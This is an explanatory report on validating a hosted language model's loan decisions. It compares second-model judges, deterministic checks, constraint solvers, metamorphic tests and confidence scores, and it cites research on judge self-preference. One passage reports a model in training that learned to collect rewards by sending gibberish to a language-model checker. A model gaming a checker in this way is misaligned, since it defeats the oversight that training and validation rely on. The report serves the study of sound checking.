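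Judges also tend to accept answers from models like themselves. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models mark free-text answers from 39 models without giving the judges an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model scored 51%.

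All nine judge models gave higher marks to models whose mistakes were similar to their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. The researchers did not show that similarity caused the higher marks, because they could not make a model less similar to a judge without changing its abilities. In a separate comparison of 130 models, they found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

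A judge may prefer its own answers because they really are better. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) addresses this by comparing how different judges rank the same medical answer. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the outside judges did. Hiding which model had written an answer made little difference, so removing the model's name from a loan decision is unlikely to solve the problem. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes earlier studies that adjusted for quality and still found judges favouring models from their own family.

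These experiments mostly concern rankings and marks, not a bank's catch rate. They still give the bank a reason to prefer having the second model make the same decision without seeing the first model's answer. The bank can then compare the two answers with ordinary software.

### Models that check their own work

The simplest check is to ask the same model whether its answer was right. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) tested this on planning and reasoning puzzles. The models were poor at finding errors, writing useful criticism and acting on it, and they often ended up with worse answers than their first guesses. They did better when an external program that never accepts a wrong answer did the checking. Letting a model make many guesses and having the program pick out a correct one also worked well, without any written criticism.

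Models have improved greatly since 2024, and many now check their work before answering. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 open-weight models on nine kinds of task. The Qwen3 models used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their answers, which may be why asking them to check again added almost nothing.

Lu and colleagues measured the benefit of a check as the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the original accuracy of the model being checked. The benefit was smallest when models checked themselves, larger when they checked others in their own family, and largest when they checked models from other families. More accurate models were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. For the bank, the benefit by this measure is 8.8 percentage points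 if errors are independent and 4.0 points if they are correlated at r = 0.5.

The gains were highest in mathematics and logic, where an external program can often check the answer instead. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) argues that some optimistic claims about self-checking came from tasks that rely on tacit knowledge, for which it is hardly possible to build a formal checker. A loan decision contains both kinds of task. A program can divide debt payments by income, but deciding whether "performance supplement" on a payslip means a one-off bonus takes some interpretation.

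### When a second model is worth using

A second model can still be useful, even with strongly correlated errors, provided the bank does not treat unflagged decisions as verified. At r = 0.5, the model flags 90 of the bank's 1,000 files, and 45 of those decisions are wrong. An officer who reread 90 random files would expect to find 9 errors. Rereading the flagged files takes the same 45 hours and finds five times as many.

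A second model is most useful for checking text when nobody can write a reliable rule for the check. It could check whether an applicant's letter contradicts the employment history on the form, or whether the reason in a decline letter matches the documents. For scientific reasoning problems, *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that agreement between different models can outperform specially trained scoring models. But the method cannot detect an error that the whole panel makes. On one chemistry problem, all four models gave the energy per mole when the answer key gave it per gram.

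New information may help more than another opinion on the same material. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examined medical questions on which eight candidate answers agreed, and found that 13% to 22% of these unanimous answers were wrong across three tests. Telling the models to argue the opposite side changed none of the 746 unanimous answers. Supplying retrieved evidence against the answers changed 14% to 27% of the wrong ones and 3% to 6% of the right ones, so most wrong answers still remained unchanged.

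The bank could give the second model the bank statements without the payslips and ask whether the salary deposits are regular. For the applicant with the bonus, the third deposit would stand out. The bank should also have someone outside the lending team write the second model's instructions, because a misreading of the policy in shared instructions would affect both models.

The bank needs to test the check on files with known correct answers before relying on it. Suppose each model is wrong on 30 of the validator's 300 files, and both are wrong on 12 of them. The probability that both are wrong is 4%, so r, the correlation between their errors, is (0.04 − 0.01) ÷ 0.09, or about 0.33. The second model caught 18 of the first model's 30 errors, or 60%, but with so few errors the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 75%. The corresponding range for r is about 0.16 to 0.53, so the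 bank would need more files to distinguish a fairly good check from a poor one.

The correlation it can accept depends on how many errors it will tolerate among decisions that no officer rereads:

- For at most 5% of agreed decisions to be wrong, r must be no higher than about 0.38.
- For at most 3%, it must be no higher than about 0.17.
- For at most 1%, even independent errors are not enough, because two models that are each 90% accurate would still agree on a wrong answer in 1.2% of the cases where they agree.

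The correlations measured among leading models are mostly at or above the first limit. A second model could therefore be worth its cost for choosing which files officers review, but the bank would need unusually good results on its own files before agreement between the models could replace that review.

The second model's overall catch rate can hide a kind of error that it rarely catches. Suppose 30 of the bank's 100 monthly errors come from averaging in one-off bonuses, and the second model catches only 3 of those but 42 of the other 70. Its overall catch rate is 45%, the same as in the example with r = 0.5, but 27 applicants with bonuses still get the wrong decision. The validator should report the catch rate for each common kind of error, and measure it again whenever either provider changes its model.

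## Deterministic checks in place of a second model

A deterministic check is a fixed program that uses no language model and gives the same result for the same input. It can do much of the checking that the invented bank might otherwise give to a second language model. It can add up an applicant's debts, compare them with the credit report and apply the lending policy's limits in a fraction of a second. It won't misread a letter the way a language model might, but it covers only the errors its author anticipated, and the author can make mistakes too.

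### Five kinds of check

The table lists the checks roughly from weakest to strongest. The first four get stronger mainly because each uses more information than the one above it.

| Check | Takes in | Returns | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format and range | The model's reply | Any field that is missing, unreadable or outside set limits | Wrong figures that look plausible |
| Recomputation | The figures in the reply | The result those figures imply, and whether the reply agrees | Correct arithmetic on wrong figures |
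| Matching to sources | The reply and the bank's records | Figures, quotations or debts that appear in one but not the other | Errors in the records, and genuine quotations that the model misunderstood |
| Policy rules | The figures and the written rules | The decision the rules require, or the rule that the model's decision breaks | Anything the policy leaves to judgement |
| Metamorphic test | The model's replies to a file and to an altered copy | Whether the two replies differ as they should | Errors that affect both replies in the same way |

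The bank can use a format and range check to require that each reply contains "approve" or "decline", that income is a positive number and that the stated confidence is between 0% and 100%. This catches garbled replies, which may become more common after the provider changes the model. It doesn't catch the incorrect $4,000 income that the model reported for the applicant with the one-off bonus, because $4,000 is an ordinary income. Recomputation also misses that error, because the model's arithmetic was correct.

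Matching requires records that a program can read. Credit reports usually reach a lender as structured data, so a program can compare each debt with the model's list. Payslips and letters are harder to match, but the bank can ask the model to quote the line behind each figure, then have a program search the document for those exact words. An invented quotation would fail this check, but the model could quote all three of the bonus applicant's payslips correctly and still wrongly average them.

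A policy rule can catch that error without covering the whole policy. For example, the bank could refer every file whose highest payslip is more than 10% above the lowest. The applicant with the bonus would then go to an officer, as would some applicants whose regular overtime varies. When many conditions interact, the bank can use a constraint solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of logical statements or proves that none exist.

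In metamorphic testing, a tester changes one input and checks that the answer responds as it should. If an applicant's debts rise and nothing else changes, a decline should not become an approval. The comparison is deterministic, but a hosted model can give different replies to the same file. Metamorphic tests can examine behaviour that the bank has no record or rule to check against, but a failed test is often weaker evidence against a particular decision than a mismatch with the credit report.

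### A missed car payment

Another invented example shows how the checks differ. The applicant wants a loan secured on her home, for which the bank's policy allows debt payments of up to 43% of income instead of the usual 40%. She earns $5,000 a month. Her debt payments, including the new loan, are $2,300, or 46% of income, so the policy requires a decline. The model misses a $300 car payment, reports debt payments of $2,000, or 40% of income, and approves the loan.

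The format check passes because every field is present and plausible. Recomputation passes because $2,000 is 40% of $5,000. The policy rule also passes if the program applies it to the model's own figures. Matching those figures against the credit report fails, because the report lists a car loan missing from the model's list. The program can then add the loan's $300, recalculate the ratio as 46% and report that the approval breaks the 43% limit. The bank should therefore match the figures before it applies the policy rules to them.

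A metamorphic test could find the same omission without anyone adding up the debts. The bank deletes the car loan from a copy of the credit report and sends the file again. The model's debt total should fall by $300, but if the model left out the loan the first time, the total will still be $2,000.

Some wrong decisions pass every check. Suppose another applicant earns $5,000, has debt payments of $1,500 and has worked for the same employer for nine years. The policy requires stable employment, and the model classifies his as stable and approves the loan. An experienced underwriter would decline, because a letter in his file shows that his depot will close in four months.

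The applicant's figures match the records, and his debt ratio is only 30%. He would easily pass a rule requiring at least a year with the current employer, and the model's replies would change in the expected direction if the bank varied his income or debts. The bank could program a search of letters for the word "close", but the next letter might say that the work is "moving to Ohio". A second language model might catch either phrase, and so might an officer with time to read the letter.

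### What a 60% catch rate achieves

Suppose the bank's full suite of checks catches 60% of wrong decisions and has a false-alarm rate of 2%. With an error rate e, a catch rate c and a false-alarm rate f, the results are:

- share of decisions flagged: e × c + (1 − e) × f = 0.06 + 0.018 = 7.8%
- share of flagged decisions that are wrong: 0.06 ÷ 0.078 = 77%
- share of passed decisions that are wrong: e × (1 − c) ÷ (1 − 0.078) = 0.04 ÷ 0.922 = 4.3%

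In a month with 1,000 files, officers would reread 78 files in 39 hours and find 60 of the 100 wrong decisions. The equally accurate second model with an error correlation of 0.5 caught 45% of wrong decisions and flagged 90 files. The suite catches more errors and flags fewer files, but it still misses 40 wrong decisions. To reduce the error rate among passed decisions to 1%, it would have to catch about 91% of wrong decisions.

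A rough single measure of a check is its catch rate minus its false-alarm rate. This is 58 percentage points for the suite and 40 for the second model, and it would be zero for a check that flags right and wrong decisions equally often. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in the programs that grade AI models during training, uses an equivalent quantity to measure how much of the intended signal remains when a check is faulty.

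These results all depend on how often the model is wrong. If a better model made only 20 wrong decisions a month, the same suite would catch 12 of them and raise about 20 false alarms, so only 38% of the flagged decisions would be wrong. If an update raised the model's error rate to 15%, the suite would flag about 107 files a month instead of 78. Chance alone usually moves the count of 78 by only 8 or 9. Because the checks stay the same, such a jump would suggest that the model or the applicants had changed, and the bank could notice it at no extra cost.

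### Measuring the two rates

A validator can measure the checks' catch rate with little effort by planting errors. The validator takes files for which reviewers already know the right decision and alters the model's replies so that the decision becomes wrong, for instance by removing a debt or counting a bonus as income. If the checks flag 120 of 200 altered replies, the catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 53% to 67%.

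That interval accounts for chance but not for which kinds of error were planted. The catch rate might be close to 100% if all 200 errors were missing debts, and close to zero if they were all misjudged letters. Planted errors are therefore best for measuring the catch rate on one kind of error at a time.

To measure how well the suite works on the model's real mix of errors, the validator needs a reviewed sample. Officers already reread the 78 flagged files and find 60 wrong decisions. Suppose the validator also rereads a random 200 of the 922 passed files and finds nine wrong decisions. That suggests about 41 wrong decisions among all the passed files, so the estimated catch rate is 60 ÷ (60 + 41), or 59%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 44% to 73%. The suite flagged 18 correct decisions and passed about 881, so its false-alarm rate is about 2%.

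Reading the 200 passed files takes 100 hours. The validator should mix in some flagged files without telling reviewers which are which, since a reviewer who knows that a file was flagged may look harder for an error.

Some false alarms are still useful. If the model misreads an applicant's income but the applicant would fail the debt limit anyway, the decline is correct, so flagging the income mismatch counts as a false alarm. But the bank may send the applicant a letter that gives a false reason for the decline. *Checking the Checkers* makes a similar point about mathematics, where a right answer reached by faulty steps counts as an error if the grader is supposed to reward valid reasoning.

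### Rules and models as answer checkers

AI developers use fixed checks on a large scale when they train models on mathematics. A program compares the model's final answer with an answer key and rewards a match. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three such programs on answers to problems from four mathematics collections. At least 99% of the answers a program accepted were right, but the programs accepted only 78% to 95% of right answers, depending on the program and the collection.

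The programs rejected 5% to 22% of right answers in mathematics and 42% to 65% in general science, which the bank would count as false alarms. In one case, the answer was 45° and the key had π/4, which is the same angle. *TinyV* (2025) found that the main cause of such rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the key. The bank would face the same problem if the model wrote "Northside Auto" and the credit report listed "Northside Auto Finance Ltd".

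Huang and colleagues also tried a combined design, in which a language model rechecks only the answers that the fixed program rejects. This design accepted about 3 percentage points more of the correct answers, with little loss of precision. The bank could use the same arrangement to decide whether two differently named debts are the same loan. It would then have to test the language model only on this question.

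Language models had a different weakness in that they sometimes accepted nonsense. When Huang and colleagues submitted answers consisting only of a meaningless symbol, such as an opening bracket, Qwen2.5-Math-7B accepted 30% of them, while the much larger Qwen2.5-72B accepted 0.4%. In one experiment, a model in training learned to collect rewards by sending single symbols or gibberish to a language-model checker. This did not happen with the fixed program. These were mostly small models, and newer ones may be harder to fool. But applicants supply some of the text in a loan file, and their wording cannot change the result of a program that only compares numbers.

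These results do not transfer directly to lending, because a mathematics program has an answer key for every problem and the bank has none for a new applicant. The bank's nearest substitutes are its written policy and the credit report, which can be out of date.

### Turning a policy into logic

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a service that checks a language model's answers against written policies. It lists mortgage approvals among the suitable uses in AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*. The process has three main steps:

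1. A language model turns the policy document into logical rules, which people can review and correct.
2. When an answer arrives, language models translate it into premises and a conclusion that use the same terms as the rules.
3. A constraint solver determines whether the rules make the conclusion true, make it false or leave it open.

Only the third step is deterministic. A solver can still be valuable there because it finds combinations of conditions that a reader would easily miss. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues) gives the example of a park that charges $37.50 in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee and then 10% tax, for a total of $35.75. A senior with $35.40 therefore seems unable to enter.

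But visitors can cover up to half the price with credit, which they buy at 60 cents per dollar. Although using credit lowers the senior discount to 25%, the solver found that $15 of credit, bought for $9, brings the total to $35.34. Two Claude models from 2025 had accepted the wrong answer that $35.40 was not enough.

An and colleagues, most of whom work for AWS, tested the service on 563 question-and-answer pairs about policy documents, running each pair three times. The service wrongly approved an answer in 10 of the 1,689 decisions. They report this as 99.4% soundness, but acknowledge that a system can score higher on this measure by withholding approval. The service approved only 14.9% of the valid answers.

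The table applies the measured rates to the bank's 1,000 decisions. It includes one language model used as a judge and SelfCheckGPT, a method that checks for inconsistencies between a model's responses.

| Method | Wrong decisions caught | Right decisions flagged | Decisions passed | Wrong among those passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS service, three translations that must agree | 98 | 766 | 136 | 1.3% |
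| AWS service, one translation | 95 | 648 | 257 | 1.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, with extended reasoning | 91 | 405 | 504 | 1.7% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 79 | 123 | 798 | 2.7% |

With three translations, about 11% of the flagged decisions would be wrong, barely more than the 10% in a random sample, so the bank's officers would learn almost nothing from a flag. The single judge would pass nearly four times as many decisions with only a slightly higher error rate. The service's caution may be justified for a chatbot that can rephrase an answer or decline to give one, as An and colleagues argue, but a lender still has to decide the 864 flagged applications.

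The result is weaker evidence against solvers than it first appears. The test used automatically generated rules that nobody had corrected. It also created wrong answers by altering the conditions in right ones, and An and colleagues acknowledge that these may not resemble the errors language models make. Translating free text also causes much of the difficulty, since the share of valid answers approved fell from 28.0% to 14.9% when three translations had to agree. The bank's model already returns its income and debt figures in labelled fields, so an ordinary program could pass them to a solver without translation.

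People can also improve the rules. An and colleagues spent several hours revising the rules generated from Ryanair's refund policy. Approvals of valid answers rose from 11 to 20 out of 44, and wrong approvals fell from two to zero out of 18. Zero out of 18 is still compatible with a true wrong-approval rate of up to about 15%.

The advertised figures can mislead buyers. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) claims "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". In An and colleagues' main test, the service recognised 15% of right answers, but a bank could take the claim to mean that it recognises 99% of them.

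The AWS documentation is more cautious and warns that a "valid" result covers only what the policy's variables capture. In its example, a student uses a fake doctor's note to claim the right to submit homework late, and the service might approve this if no variable records whether a note is genuine. The applicant whose depot is closing would pass the check for the same reason. The documentation also says calculations with exponents may cause the service to time out. The formula for a loan's monthly payment contains an exponent, so the bank should calculate the payment in ordinary code first.

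*PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026) turns a company's policy on confidentiality agreements into fixed rules and a list of small questions. A language model answers the questions from the document, and a program applies the rules to the answers. At the bank, the hosted model could answer "Does any letter give an end date for this job?" while a program made the decision. The model could still answer wrongly, but an officer could check a short answer against one letter much faster than a decision on the whole file.

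### Changing one input

Metamorphic testing is useful when nobody knows the right answer, because it needs only a rule about how two answers should relate. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, collected 191 such rules from earlier research and tried 36 of them on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2. A typical rule was that rewording the input should not change the answer. In about 560,000 tests, the models broke the rules 18% of the time on average, with rates for individual rules ranging from 0% to 80%.

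Because the questions came from collections with known answers, Cho and colleagues could also see what the tests missed:

| | Original answer right | Original answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Test passed | 53% | 27% |
| Test failed | 11% | 10% |

A single test therefore caught about 27% of wrong answers (10 out of 37) and flagged about 17% of right ones (11 out of 64). The difference is 10 percentage points, far below the 58 points for the bank's illustrative suite. A model that misunderstands a question often misunderstands the altered version in the same way, so the two answers agree.

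When the original answer is right, a failed test can still reveal a fault, because the model may have answered the altered question wrongly. Metamorphic tests are therefore better for showing that a model is unreliable than for deciding whether to accept a particular answer. The three models are now old, so their failure rates are weak evidence about current models, but current models can probably also make the same error on both versions of a question.

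Many of the failures were false alarms produced by the tests. Cho and colleagues reviewed 937 failures by hand and judged about 60% to be real faults. False alarms can arise because language is ambiguous and a rewording can change the meaning. Errors can also come from the language model that made some of the changes, or from the software that compared free-text answers for similarity of meaning. *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes the testing tool, reports that false alarms made up 0% to 70% of the reviewed failures, depending on the rule and the task.

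The bank can avoid much of this trouble by changing numbers instead of words. If a program adds $500 to a monthly debt payment, the bank knows exactly what changed, and comparing "approve" with "decline" requires no interpretation. The bank can also swap the applicant's name or reorder the bank statements, neither of which should affect the decision. As with any test of a hosted model, the bank should run the original file more than once.

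Each test needs two or three calls to the model, according to *LLMORPH*, which is few enough to test a validator's sample and perhaps every file near the limit. Fixing the faults the tests reveal is harder. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), an overview of the method, notes that a failed test of ordinary software points to a specific place in the code, while the cause of a language model's failure may lie among billions of learned numbers. A bank that rents its model cannot change those numbers, but it can rewrite the model's instructions or refer the affected kind of file to officers.

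### Fixed tests can be wrong

Even tests that experts have reviewed can contain many faults. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that AI developers used to compare models. In each task, a model changes some code, and fixed tests check whether the change works. Three experts had independently reviewed each task before OpenAI released the set in 2024.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that one of the company's models did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task. They found serious faults in the tests or task descriptions of 82 tasks (59.4%), so at least 16% of the whole benchmark is faulty.

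In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. For one task, the tests checked for a function called "get_annotation", which the description did not mention. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the description.

OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the set's 731 public tasks are broken. Five engineers reviewed each suspicious task and judged 34.1% of the full set to be broken, while AI agents supervised by a researcher put the figure at 27.4%. An independent auditor had already reported in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable.

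These audits found some tests so strict that they reject working code, like a loan check that raises a false alarm because a lender's name has a different ending. They also found tests too weak to catch incomplete work, like a loan check that never looks at the credit report. The engineers named weak tests as the most common fault in 9.4% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents. A bank that investigates only its alarms would never find weak checks, so it also needs to reread files that passed.

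### Who writes the checks

The main argument for fixed checks is that they do not share a language model's errors. This is largely true of a program that compares two lists of debts, because it was not trained on the model's data. It is less true of recomputation, which takes its figures from the model and so repeats any mistake in them. It may not be true at all of a rule whose author made the same mistake about the policy as the model.

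If the lending team built the income check from its payslip-averaging spreadsheet, the check would confirm the mistaken approval of the applicant with the bonus. It would also raise an alarm whenever the model correctly ignored a bonus. The team might then change the model's instructions until the alarms stopped, introducing the error into a model that had been correct. The Federal Reserve's April 2026 guidance identifies reliance on common assumptions, data or methods as a way several models can fail together, and the same reasoning applies to a model and its checks.

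A language model can also write the checks. *interwhen* (2026) describes a system in which a leading model turns a written policy into checking programs. In one version, the model writes a formal specification, then a program and a mathematical proof that the program meets the specification. But the proof cannot show that the specification matches the policy. If the bank's policy excluded bonuses from "regular income" and the model's specification included them, the program would pass the proof and still apply the wrong rule.

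*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) has a similar gap. A fixed program checks the generated rules for syntax errors and contradictions, but a language model judges whether they reflect the original instructions. Ron and colleagues found that programs written by coding agents can fail together, which suggests that a different model would not reliably catch a misreading.

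Vendors are automating more of these steps. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025) announces a feature that writes test questions and answers for a policy. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) announces one that changes the rules until they pass the customer's tests. Both features save labour, but a bank that accepted the generated rules, tests and corrections without reading them would have no independent check. At a minimum, someone outside the lending team should write the tests from the policy itself and keep some of them out of the correction process.

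Having people review the rules takes a lot of work. An and colleagues converted a 274-page document into 1,467 rules. At three minutes per rule, one person would need about 73 hours to review them, and would still have to work out how they interact.

*Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) studies rules that determine who may use a computer system, and finds that language models explain such rules fluently but not precisely enough to rely on. When people used a tool that describes exactly which requests the rules allow, their accuracy on the hardest part of reviewing changes to the rules rose from 39% to 93%. A bank could similarly show its underwriters a range of applicants whom its rules would accept and ask whether any should be declined.

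### Where the chain of checking ends

A bank that uses a second model to check the first must also validate the second. If it uses a third model for that, the third needs validating too, and the chain has no natural end.

A fixed program can end the chain because people can inspect it and control when it changes, which they cannot do with a hosted model. Some rules are simple enough to test completely. The debt limit, for example, has about 200 million cases if the test covers incomes up to $20,000 and debt payments up to $10,000, both in whole dollars. A computer can run them all in minutes and compare the results with those of a program the validator wrote separately. No similar test is possible for a language model that reads letters.

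The program still needs testing before use and after any change to the policy or the data it receives. If the credit bureau renames the field for car loans, for example, a poorly written program might find no car loans in any report and pass every file that omits them. Planting a few known errors each week would expose the failure quickly. The bank may have to assign this work explicitly, because simple rule-based programs fall outside the Federal Reserve's definition of a model and staff may not consider them part of model validation.

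### What remains for a second model

The value of a second model depends on which errors the fixed checks leave behind. The bank's 100 wrong decisions a month might divide like this:

| Cause of the wrong decision | Wrong decisions | Caught by the suite |
|---|---|---|
| Missed or misread debts | 30 | 27 |
| One-off bonus counted as regular income | 30 | 24 |
| Policy condition overlooked | 12 | 9 |
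| Letters, employment or explanations misjudged | 28 | 0 |

For the first three causes, fixed checks can do most of what a second model would do. They are cheaper, give the same result for the same input, and show the officer exactly what failed, such as a missing $300 car payment. Using another language model to repeat the arithmetic or reread a structured credit report would add a new source of error.

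Catching errors from the last cause requires reading the text, so the bank needs a second model or an officer. If a second model reviewed only the 922 decisions that passed the suite, and it caught 45% of the remaining errors and flagged 5% of the right decisions, officers would have another 62 files to reread. They would find 18 more errors in about 31 hours, and the error rate among decisions that passed both checks would fall from 4.3% to 2.6%. That estimate may be optimistic, because most of the 40 errors left after the suite are misjudgments of text, and the second model may well misread the same letters as the first.

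## Getting a confidence signal out of a hosted model

The invented bank's fixed checks leave about 40 of the month's 100 wrong decisions among the 922 files that passed (all the bank's figures are illustrative). A confidence score could help officers find them if wrong decisions tended to score lower than right ones. The hosted model already returns one score, its stated confidence, and the bank can build others by asking the model again or by studying how it did on past files.

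### What access to the inside would add

A customer of a hosted model cannot see the full set of output scores, which give the probability of every possible next token, or the model's activations, which are the intermediate numbers it computes while processing the file. Anyone who runs a model on their own machines can see both. Researchers can train a small program on the activations to predict whether an answer is right.

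Not having access to a hosted model's activations may matter less than it seems. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) compares two versions of the same kind of confidence predictor across nine open models. The version that used the model's own activations reached an average AUC of 0.708, while the version that used only the text of the question and answer, converted into numbers by a separate model, reached 0.705. The comparison covers a single method, tested on mathematics and general-knowledge questions, and another method might get more out of the activations.

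### Token probabilities, where a provider returns them

Some providers return part of the output scores as logprobs, the logarithms of token probabilities. Suppose the bank's model writes its decision as a single token, with a logprob of −0.105 for "approve" and −2.303 for "decline". Raising e to those powers gives 90% and 10%, so the bank can use 90% as its confidence score without another call. For an answer of several tokens, researchers often take the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so that long answers don't score lower just because they are long.

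Customers of the leading hosted models often cannot get logprobs. Google introduced them for Gemini on Vertex AI in July 2025, as Dong (2025) announced in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a developer later reported that requests to Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had worked until that day, then failed with an error saying the model does not support logprobs. Another forum user, J_Kvt, reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that neither of those models returned logprobs, but Gemini 2.5 Flash still did.

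Whether OpenAI's models return logprobs depends on whether they reason before replying. Microsoft, which also hosts these models, lists logprobs among the features that reasoning models do not support. With reasoning switched off, users in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* got the chosen token's logprob from GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.3-codex and 5.4, although requests for the runner-up tokens often failed. This option may be disappearing, because OpenAI's guide to GPT-6.1 Sol says the model does not support the "none" setting for reasoning. If the restriction on reasoning models still applies, users of GPT-6.1 Sol cannot get logprobs at all.

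*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) lists Claude, Amazon's Bedrock service and OpenAI among the interfaces that return no logprobs. Including OpenAI is too sweeping if the users' tests are right. Much of this evidence comes from forum posts about interfaces that change often, so the bank should send a test request to the exact model it uses.

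The bank should also send that request in the format it uses. In another forum post, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer who wanted logprobs as a confidence signal got an empty list whenever he required the reply to follow a fixed data structure. The bank needs such a structure so that its software can read the decision and the extracted figures. Switching off reasoning could do more harm. If it raised the error rate from 10% to 14%, officers would have 40 more errors a month to find, and a slightly better confidence score would probably not make up for that.

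Token probabilities also become less informative when a model reasons first. Zollo and colleagues used open models and could see every probability, but the probability of the final answer's tokens had an average AUC of only 0.622 and an average calibration error (the typical gap between confidence and the share of answers that are right) of 0.296. This is probably because the written reasoning usually ends by naming the answer, so the answer's tokens already have a probability close to 1 when the model writes them.

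Post-training, in which a developer turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, can worsen a model's calibration. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was less well calibrated after post-training than before. Zollo and colleagues cite several more recent studies that found overconfidence in reasoning models after post-training. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* reports that post-training is one of several influences on calibration, along with a model's size and reasoning ability. The bank can rent only the finished assistant, so it cannot use the earlier, possibly better calibrated version.

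Even for a fixed answer, the token probability depends on the text before it. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, collected answers from five small open models on four sets of questions, then measured the probability of the same answers after different prompts. The average was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt used to collect the answers, which asked for a guess and a probability.

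The ranking changed too, with the token probability's average AUC rising from 0.568 to 0.757. The models' stated confidence, which Kim and Kang held fixed, had an AUC of 0.702. A researcher could therefore have concluded that either signal was better, depending on where the token probability came from. Most of the shift came from the wording of the instruction.

The bank would normally see the probability under the prompt that produced the reply, and this experiment favours that probability. But a cutoff chosen in January may no longer suit the scores if the lending team rewrites its instructions in March. Kim and Kang did not test closed models or models that reason before answering.

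### Stated confidence

The bank gets a stated confidence by adding one line to its instructions. This takes no extra call and works with any hosted model.

Xiong and colleagues found in 2023 that models tended to overstate their confidence, and newer models still can. In the tests by Zollo and colleagues, stated confidence had an average calibration error of 0.268 and an AUC of 0.635, even with the best of ten prompts. The quality of stated confidence also varies with the questions. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) reports a calibration error for GPT-4.1 of 0.021 on multiple-choice science questions and 0.325 on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. The bank can therefore learn little about loan files from a provider's figure for one kind of question.

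Models also use very few distinct values when they state their confidence. Merdjanovska and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B, an open model, to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative and to state its confidence. It used only eight values across the whole dataset (60%, 65%, 70%, 75%, 85%, 90%, 95% and 98%) and gave 95% for more than half of its answers. They saw similar clustering on three other datasets and with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

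With so few values, a user has few places to put a cutoff. By rejecting the least confident 23.6% of Qwen's answers, a user would get 97.9% accuracy on the rest. Anyone who insisted on 98% would have to reject 39.7%, because no cutoff lies in between. The bank would have the same difficulty if its 1,000 files came back like this:

| Stated confidence | Files |
|---|---|
| 85% | 80 |
| 90% | 220 |
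| 95% | 550 |
| 98% | 150 |

Officers with time to reread 200 files could take the 80 at the lowest confidence level, but the next level up would add 220 more. They would have to choose 120 of those by some other means.

Merdjanovska and colleagues propose a finer confidence score that weights each digit by its probability. Suppose the model writes "95", with an 80% chance that the first digit is 9 and a 20% chance that it is 8, and a 70% chance that the second is 5 and a 30% chance that it is 0. The weighted score is 10 × 8.8 + 3.5 = 91.5. On the film reviews, this method produced 630 different values instead of eight, and rejecting 28.1% of answers was enough to reach 98% accuracy. The average AUC over the four datasets rose only from 0.661 to 0.670, so the main benefit is a wider choice of cutoffs. The method also needs logprobs. Without them, a user can ask four times and average the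 stated confidence scores, which gave an AUC of 0.678 at about four times the cost.

The wording of an answer can also affect the confidence a model states in it. Kim and Kang supplied the answers and had the models write only the probability. A right answer received just 0.056 more confidence on average than another model's wrong answer to the same question, and in 68% of pairs it received the same or less. On trivia questions, replacing one accepted form of a right answer with the dataset's preferred form raised confidence by 0.114. A wrong answer phrased in a familiar way could easily receive high confidence.

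### Setting an answer against its rivals

A model may give high confidence to several answers that cannot all be true. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, use this inconsistency to correct the stated figure. Their method, DINCO, could work on the income of the applicant with the one-off bonus as follows:

1. The model gives a regular monthly income of $4,000 and, when asked, states 90% confidence in it.
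2. The bank asks the model for plausible alternatives, and it returns $3,400 and $3,600.
3. In separate calls, the model states 70% confidence in $3,400 and 20% in $3,600.
4. The three figures add up to 180%, so the bank divides 90% by 1.8 and gets 50%.
5. The bank asks for the income several more times. If 80% of those answers are $4,000, it averages 80% and 50% to get 65%.

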